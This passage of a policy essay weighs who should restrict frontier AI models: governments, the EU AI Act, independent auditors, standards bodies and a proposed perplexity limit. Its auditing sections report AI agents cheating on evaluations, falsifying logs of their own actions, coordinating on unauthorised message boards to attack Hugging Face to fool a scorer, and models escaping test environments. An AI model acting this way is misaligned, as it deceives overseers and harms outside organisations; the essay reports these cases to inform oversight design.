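Governments also want to use powerful models, which gives them a second reason to restrict others' access. When the White House objected to giving 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, it was partly concerned that the government would not have enough computing power left. This concern is unrelated to whether those organisations would have used the model safely.

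The NSA has the sharpest conflict of interest. It protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that finds unknown flaws could help its attacks but also threaten the networks it defends. The agency reportedly kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it. Someone stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. If the NSA decided when a model is too powerful, it might set the threshold low to keep good models away from foreign defenders, or it might tolerate risky internal uses because it wants the results.

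The June order offers some protection against hoarding. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the NSA's director still decides which models count as covered, and the public can't see the benchmark he uses.

### Slow laws and national borders

The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's launch, but legislatures take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and didn't gain the power to enforce it against general-purpose models until August 2026. Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. Waiting for a statute means accepting several generations of models without one.

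An agency that already has legal authority can act quickly, however. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, although many other countries had already done so. Similarly, a law on frontier models could let an agency order a short emergency pause, then require the agency to publish its reasons and defend them before a judge. Under such a law, Fable's users would have lost access for a few days, and Anthropic would have had a forum in which to present its test results.

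No national law can fully govern models that are built and used across borders. The United States could switch off Fable for the whole world, but it couldn't remove Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says found the same flaws. A national restriction therefore works best while the country's own companies are clearly ahead, and loses most of its value once a foreign rival publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. It can also affect people abroad who can't vote against the officials responsible. A hospital in Lyon, for example, may depend on a model that officials in Washington can withdraw.

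### The European alternative

The EU's AI Act applies the strictest duties to a model if the developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or if the European Commission designates it using criteria listed in the Act. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, and can later ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

The Commission can then demand documents. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself, through the developer's servers or with deeper access such as source code. It can request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about such a risk. Before requesting safeguards, a restriction or a recall, it should normally hear from the company, except in an emergency. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

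| | US controls on Fable 5 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The two named in the letter | Those above a published computing threshold, or designated on published criteria |
| Grounds for restriction | National security, without details | Breach of the Act or systemic risk |
| Developer's chance to respond | Telephone calls | A hearing, except in an emergency |
| Review by a court | Very limited | Court of Justice |
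| Strongest known use by late November 2026 | Worldwide shutdown | Requests for information |

The EU's AI Act is fairer to developers, but its computing threshold determines only which models the strictest duties cover. The Commission must still judge whether a particular model's risk is acceptable, and the term "systemic risk" gives it wide discretion. The Act adds a requirement that the Commission give reasons that a court can examine.

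So far the Commission has mostly asked questions, and by late November it hadn't publicly requested a restriction on any frontier model. Its enforcement powers are new, and a regulator should gather facts before it restricts anything. But by the standard of Rosenbacke and colleagues, its claimed power to remove a model is still unproven.

The fines may also be too small. The developer in the earlier example would lose $3 billion in sales by restricting its model. If its worldwide turnover were $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, so it could make more money by keeping the model on sale and paying the fine, though it would also risk further fines and angering European customers. By contrast, Anthropic obeyed the order in the Commerce Department's letter the same evening, even though it thought the order was wrong.

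## Independent auditors

Supporters of independent audits hope to get expert judgment from someone who has neither a developer's interest in launching a model nor a government's interest in using it. Their case assumes that an outsider can learn enough about a model to judge it, that the outsider gains nothing from the answer, and that people with the power to act will act on what the outsider finds.

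In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information can't replace audits, because many details of a model's safeguards are rightly secret and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors already deal with this problem by reading a company's private books and publishing a conclusion that investors can use. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they might gain from a bigger market for audits. But much of what they propose, such as limits on how much an auditor may earn from one client, would constrain such organisations.

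### Four tests of independence

Almost any outside firm can call itself independent. Four questions show how far it is:

1. Who chooses the auditor?
2. Who pays it?
3. What may it see?
4. What follows from a bad finding?

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one or drop a strict one. Even a fee that doesn't depend on the result can give an auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If it fails the developer in the first year, it still collects that year's fee but risks losing the other $9 million. In other industries, the usual warning sign of dependence is a single client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's income. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier AI has too few companies for such a limit to be practical. An auditor that worked for only five developers,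 at equal fees, would get 20% of its income from each.

An honest auditor can still be wrong if it sees only what the company chooses to show. The company can also influence auditors that take no money, because they need an invitation to test the next model. The company may be able to edit bad findings or keep them secret. If it can't, the findings may embarrass it or require a regulator to act.

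### How much an auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far to trust an audit. The levels depend mostly on how much access the auditor has. An auditor with black-box access can only send a model requests and read its output, while one with white-box access can also examine the weights and everything else inside the model. Gray-box access is in between.

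| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Ready when (estimate of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; systems the company doesn't mention | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; samples of training logs; records of incidents and decisions; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
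| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and site inspections at short notice | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Perhaps late 2027 |

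The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. The paper acknowledges that these are loose guesses, but even the highest is far less than the $3 billion in sales that the developer in the earlier example would lose by restricting its model, so cost is a poor excuse for a shallow audit. Secrecy is a better reason to limit an audit, because each additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them.

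At the first two levels, the auditor has to assume that the company isn't lying to it. That is a strange assumption to make when checking a company that badly wants to launch, though it may be fair for one that invites scrutiny.

An audit can also be accurate but too narrow. A developer might run a well-protected public model alongside an internal research model with broader permissions and weaker controls. An auditor that examined only the public model could truthfully report that it was safe, and readers might conclude that the whole company was safe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to assess whole companies, including their internal models, computing hardware and decision-making. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the model or its safeguards change, since a new tool or a looser filter can make a month-old finding false.

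### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some plants and kept it for the rest.

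The experiment covered 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, puts the number under the new system at 233. For those plants, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
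3. They sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Some auditors seem not to have taken readings at all. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical spread between readings.

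This is strong evidence that the same kind of auditors, doing the same job, report differently when the company they inspect no longer hires them. In an AI version, frontier developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and a public body could assign auditors by lot and pay them from the fund.

However, the result may not carry over in full. The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, and a legislature that copied only the central fund might see much less benefit. Random assignment also needs plenty of competent auditors. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks, a developer will know all of them well, whichever one is assigned.

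AI audits would also be harder to check by repeating them. A second technician measuring a chimney's emissions can expect a reading similar to the first, but two good AI testers can get very different results from the same model, so a discrepancy wouldn't show that either had lied. Technicians could still repeat the simpler parts of an audit, for example by rerunning a sample of tests or comparing the audited model with the one on sale.

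The honest reports also went to Gujarat's pollution regulator, which could act on them by closing a plant or having its water and electricity cut off. Without that threat, the plants would have had less reason to clean up, even if the readings were accurate.

### Ratings paid for by the rated

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's had a similar conflict of interest, with far more money at stake. A bank that packaged thousands of mortgages into securities needed ratings for them, because many pension funds and insurers could buy only highly rated investments. The bank paid for the rating, and it could show its plans to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade.

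The commission that investigated the crisis for Congress found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest doesn't explain all of this, because the agencies also relied on models that greatly underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country at once. An agency with no conflict could have made the same mistake. But if only one agency had corrected its models, it would have given lower ratings and lost business to its rivals, so the way banks paid for ratings also discouraged agencies from finding the error.

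The rating agencies' defenders used to say that reputation would keep the agencies honest, because a discredited agency's ratings are worthless. Brundage and colleagues rely partly on the same idea when they write that auditors' reputations rest almost entirely on the quality of their work. Before 2008, reputation didn't protect investors, because the agencies were paid by customers other than the investors who suffered from bad ratings. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't leave auditors dependent on the companies they audit.

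This reform may be politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign credit rating agencies to new securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law replaced the board with a requirement to study the idea, and banks still choose who rates their securities.

### Three answers about one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, differs from the rating agencies because it declines payment from AI companies for such assessments. Its work in 2026 is a better test of the first premise, that an outsider can learn enough.

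METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. It gives the model software tasks, notes how long each takes a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating.

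| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the range the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the first figure roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the last at nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. If a regulator had set the threshold for restriction at 40 hours, it would have cleared GPT-5.6 Sol under the first method and restricted it under either of the others. There is a case for each method, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task, but breaking into its own test shows an ability that should worry a regulator.

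METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. On the most important question, whether the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, it still concluded that the model had not. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on OpenAI's own scores from other tests, which the company had supplied.

The terms were also restrictive. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result and understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had accepted the same review clause when it evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR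 deserves credit for being more open about its limits than most auditors, but a less scrupulous evaluator could accept the same terms without disclosing them.

The evaluation also covered OpenAI's safety practices. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, but METR's post, published on 26 June, doesn't mention the boards. Less than two weeks after the post, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and another model began to organise an attack from a new board.

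### Six days inside OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

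The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test that included many impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had also learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. The investigators' report was 91 pages long, and the one OpenAI published the same day was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

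About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. An audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed that model. In January, Brundage and colleagues had warned against limiting audits in this way.

On the four tests, the inquiry did well on money, fairly well on access, and poorly on the other two. OpenAI invited the investigators and agreed on seven questions with them, including one it had requested about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. It paid no fee but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back, and they ended with about 1,300 transcripts, which they think covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. They could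 not question the main model, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the work.

The material was too much for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. Auditors will face this problem again as incidents involve more agents. They could reduce it by using a different company's model, if the audited company let them share its secrets with that company.

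The inquiry's largest gap was that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned fixes would prevent a repeat. METR thinks a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months, should trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge the company's remedies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI cleared Astra for release six days after the report appeared. By then outsiders had confirmed what the agents did in July, but the inquiry had given them no way to judge whether the new controls would stop other agents from doing the same.

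A permanent evaluator inside a company could watch such decisions as they happened, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at their third level. In September, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The six days in August don't count towards that promise, because they came before it and concerned a single incident. To show it has kept its word, a company would need to name the evaluators, publish their terms, and let them report a bad finding without its approval.

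### When the test does the damage

Testing a model for hacking is dangerous because the tester has to let the model try. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems after someone accidentally left them in an environment that wasn't sealed off. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

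Developers sometimes pay outside firms to run test environments, but an independent firm can misconfigure a network too. Each additional tester is another place from which a model can escape, and deeper audits add to the risk because they often require versions of the model with the safety filters off. A licence for auditors should therefore cover how they contain a model as well as whom they work for. It should also specify who notifies the victims if a model escapes, because the developer and the testing firm could each leave that to the other.

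### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check that they comply with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

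An earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the governor signed it, shows how legislators meant the audits to work:

- The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make it read them on site and forbid copies.
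- The auditor reports any significant breaches and assesses the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor signs the report.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also gets a redacted copy.

These rules give auditors good access. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, largely as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment, except that the rules ban payment by result and shared financial interests. The auditor checks only whether the developer has met the act's requirements, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company could therefore pass by setting its own threshold high enough, as it could under the White House accord.

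California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September that deal mainly with auditors. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. CIO Dive reports that the law sets out how these organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law. It also reports that AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

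LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises a version of the bill from before it was signed, which would have barred auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months and protected whistleblowers on the auditors' staff. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an even earlier version that set minimum standards for audits carried out under other state laws, and a register built that way does little until another law requires an audit.

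California's approach is a more useful starting point if the main problem is bad auditors, because the state can refuse to certify them, while Illinois's is more useful if the main problem is companies that never bring in an auditor. Neither approach would have revealed OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal in time, since an annual audit could come many months after an incident.

### Work for public bodies

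Some researchers would give the most sensitive audit work to the state. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared how nine high-risk industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medical software, divide audits between public and private bodies. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were uncertain, where outsiders could suffer serious harm, and where checking a company's claims was expensive or exposed sensitive information.

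Applying this pattern to AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Under public supervision, private firms could run black-box tests and audit a company's security and management. The reasoning is that a public body doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract, can get security clearances, and can use legal powers to demand access, while private firms can hire and expand faster. In a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU, the public body might need hundreds of staff.

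The study describes who audits what but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Its recommendation assumes that these industries have mostly chosen suitable auditors, but they haven't always done so. It counts aviation safety among the areas with high public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees helped certify the 737 MAX. A public auditor can also share its government's conflicts of interest, as the NSA would if it were the auditor.

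Brundage and colleagues would rather combine the two. They want private auditors to do most of the work. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would inspect them and revoke the accreditation of bad ones, using standards approved by the government. The nonprofit would resemble the board that Congress created to supervise financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It should make lenient auditing riskier, but companies could still choose the most lenient accredited firm.

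### Reporting without stopping

Even an excellent auditor usually can't restrict a model. In Illinois, an auditor's report may lead the attorney general to seek a penalty, but a $3 million penalty is a thousandth of what the developer in the earlier example would lose by holding its model back. If an auditor finds that a model is dangerous but the paperwork is in order, it may have no violation to report.

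Legislators could give auditors a veto. Auditors could then restrict a model based on their own findings, but this would let a private firm that doesn't answer to voters decide how much danger the public must accept. And a developer that could lose billions from one auditor's refusal would have much more reason to pressure the firm, sue it or hire away its staff. It would be safer to require someone else to respond to the findings. For example, a law could require a regulator to decide within ten days of a bad finding whether to restrict the model, and limit access to vetted users until then.

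The release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far the present system is from letting independent auditors decide. METR published its evaluation on the day OpenAI announced the model, and the White House set the limit on early customers.

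## Standards bodies

A standards body defines a common measure and a procedure for applying it, and leaves others to use them, as the auditor and regulator did in the Heron example.

One argument for having standards bodies decide when a model is too powerful is that developers now do this inconsistently. METR compared twelve published safety frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, according to Anterola and colleagues. Developers often use private tests to measure their models against these thresholds, so two companies can claim to have kept similar promises even if one used a much easier test. That company can release its model sooner, which puts pressure on stricter rivals to relax their own standards. Anterola and colleagues propose giving every developer the same minimum threshold and the same way of measuring it. Companies could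 still set stricter limits, but they could no longer gain an advantage by choosing an easier test.

This is a strong argument for a common test. Whether a standards body should write it depends on who sits on its committees and how long they take.

### From committee draft to legal duty

The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. A member proposes a standard, and if enough others agree, a working group of experts writes a draft. The members comment on the draft, the experts revise it, and the members vote. Under ISO's rules, consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point, so not everyone has to agree. But a determined group can hold up a clause for months, and the easiest way to resolve an objection is often to make the wording vaguer.

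Companies can ignore a published standard until a contract or law requires them to follow it. For example, a private American association writes the National Electrical Code, and many states and cities enforce it.

The EU has a more formal process. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, checks the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method is good enough, so most follow the standard.

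JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the final vote if it passed the earlier public enquiry. Their new target was the last quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after the Commission's request.

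These standards won't settle whether a frontier model is too powerful. The Commission requested them for "high-risk systems", such as software that sorts job applications. Frontier developers can instead rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, under which each developer defines its own levels of risk. The international standards have a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues find that ISO's existing standards on AI risk mostly deal with narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. They also find no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier models, so a committee has little settled knowledge to write down.

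### The American testing centre

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is CAISI, the testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre tests models and writes guidance on how others should test them. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. A shared way to measure it would help outsiders judge trials like Anthropic's on biological weapons.

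The centre is poorly equipped for the job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). OpenAI was spending that much every 20 days on its search for past incidents. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

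The centre is also becoming less independent of the people who decide on releases. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The move might bring the centre more money and attention, and a White House official attributed it to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. But the White House bargains with developers over individual models. If the officials who bargain also supervise the people who write the test, they can change a result by changing the test, which a developer would find much harder to challenge than an order.

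### Who writes the text

Committee work is slow and usually unpaid, so the experts who do it tend to have an employer with an interest in the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The 55% figure is only a rough guide to industry's influence, because many consultants have technology companies as clients but some advise public bodies. But companies also employ many of the people who understand the systems, and a committee without them might write a test that doesn't measure anything useful.

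A standards body that is open to everyone can still be easy to capture. In 1980 the association behind the National Electrical Code was due to vote on whether to allow plastic pipes for wiring in buildings. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that competition law applied to what the steel companies had done, but by then the vote had kept the rival product out of the code for years.

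The experts may also decide, without realizing it, how much danger the public must bear. Suppose a model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a network is dangerous, and one that succeeds in 2% is not. If the committee tests each model twenty times, it has to decide how many successes should trigger a restriction.

| Successes that trigger a restriction | Chance of clearing the dangerous model | Chance of restricting the safe model |
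|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 33% |
| Three | 68% | 1% |

Statisticians can calculate the table, but they can't say which row is right because that depends on how bad each mistake would be. A committee whose members mostly work for developers is likely to notice the harm from false restrictions first. More attempts would reduce both errors, but the committee would still have to decide how much of each to accept.

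Many standards do not set a limit on acceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42001, the main standard for managing AI inside an organisation, requires a company to set its own criteria. Anthropic obtained certification under it in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has an orderly process, but a company with an equally orderly process could be certified even if the limit it set was reckless.

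### Three years to write, fourteen months to outgrow

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, show how much AI models can improve in that time. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

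The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set between them. A June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections may explain part of the rise of more than 90 percentage points, but hardly all of it.

Tests of hacking or virology can go out of date in the same way as FrontierMath, which doesn't itself measure danger. If a committee had started writing a standard around FrontierMath's Tier 4 when it launched, the test would have stopped distinguishing between the best models almost two years before the standard came out. The committee might also have written the test's faulty problems into a text with legal force.

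Standards bodies could separate the parts of a standard that change slowly from those that change fast. Similarly, the World Health Organization recommends new strains for flu vaccines twice a year, while the methods for making and approving the vaccines change much more slowly. An AI standard could fix the rules on access, number of attempts and reporting, and leave a small group to replace the test questions every few months. That group could then make the test easier or harder without the long consultation that gives a standard its authority, so its members would need the same protection from developers' influence that auditors need.

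### A limit on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree on common limits based on it "and other measurements". Measuring perplexity doesn't require a new set of questions each year.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root, 1/4, is the model's typical probability for a correct token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so on average the model was as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

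Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. The table shows the figures that Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* takes from the essay, alongside the perplexity each implies if OpenAI, like most researchers, uses natural logarithms.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Implied perplexity | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
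| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki's limit would apply to training, so it would take effect before a dangerous model existed. Developers would promise not to train models below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor them better. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because AI could produce a rapid series of advances in training as soon as 2027.

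Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist named neither the first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has settled how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. Without those details, a developer could declare its own monitoring good enough and continue development.

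A larger problem is that perplexity doesn't measure danger. It is an average over a whole text, and most texts contain little about viruses or software flaws. A model trained without virology data would contain much less information about pathogens but could get almost the same score on computer code. OpenAI measured its own figures on internal code.

The score also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training, or letting the model reason at length before it answers, can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have treated the two models as about equally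 powerful.

Pachocki's best answer is that a test of particular abilities detects only the abilities its designers thought of. Nobody knew in advance that mathematical discoveries would appear at around 0.76, and he says OpenAI may not be testing for whatever comes next. A limit on general ability could protect people from dangers no one has identified. It would also restrict many harmless abilities, so it suits a decision-maker who thinks the next surprise could do great harm.

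Comparing models from different companies would require adjusting for how each developer's software splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 700, but one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. The first model's loss is 0.70 per token and the second's is 0.54, so a limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a naive comparison would count against Anthropic because its models use more tokens per word. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and OpenAI researchers replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard.

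Choosing the level is harder, because no one knows the lowest loss that any model could reach. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if that minimum is 0.60, but half of it if the minimum is 0.66. A committee could therefore agree on a number without knowing how large a jump in ability it was allowing.

A developer might also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it would be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, though not if a developer sabotages a model's score on a known text. A standards body could help by choosing the text, keeping it secret and running the measurement itself. Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and a perplexity limit would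 account for those gains. The two limits miss different things, so using both would make sense.

Rivals have been cautious. Neither OpenAI's post nor TechCrunch's report mentioned any other developer agreeing, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Zvi writes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but hasn't named one. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* quotes Meta's Alexandr Wang calling for urgent progress on safety, but not endorsing perplexity. Ajeya Cotra of METR was more positive and hoped other companies would publish their scores too. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by going first, which makes its offer more credible than a call for limits alone.

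### Would the agreement be legal?

Competition law could stop developers from adopting a common limit even if they all wanted one. American courts treat most agreements between rivals to limit output as illegal, even when the rivals mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. Courts are more lenient towards technical standards, such as the shape of a plug, and usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. But a promise not to train a better model looks more like a limit on output than a technical standard.

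European law raises the same problem. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A court might be persuaded to allow an AI limit because it would be meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' deal left the public with dirtier air. The Commission normally accepts agreements on standards if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent and nobody is obliged to comply. But Pachocki's limit would be of little use unless every leading developer complied.

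Mint reports that Sam Altman has linked the proposal to the standards companies promised under the White House accord. The president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from competition law, though Congress could. Developers would face much less legal risk if a standards body published a way to measure perplexity and a legislature decided what limit, if any, to set on it.

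## Customers and users

A customer can restrict a model without a committee or a statute, by refusing to buy it or by insisting on conditions first. People who would leave the decision to customers make three claims:

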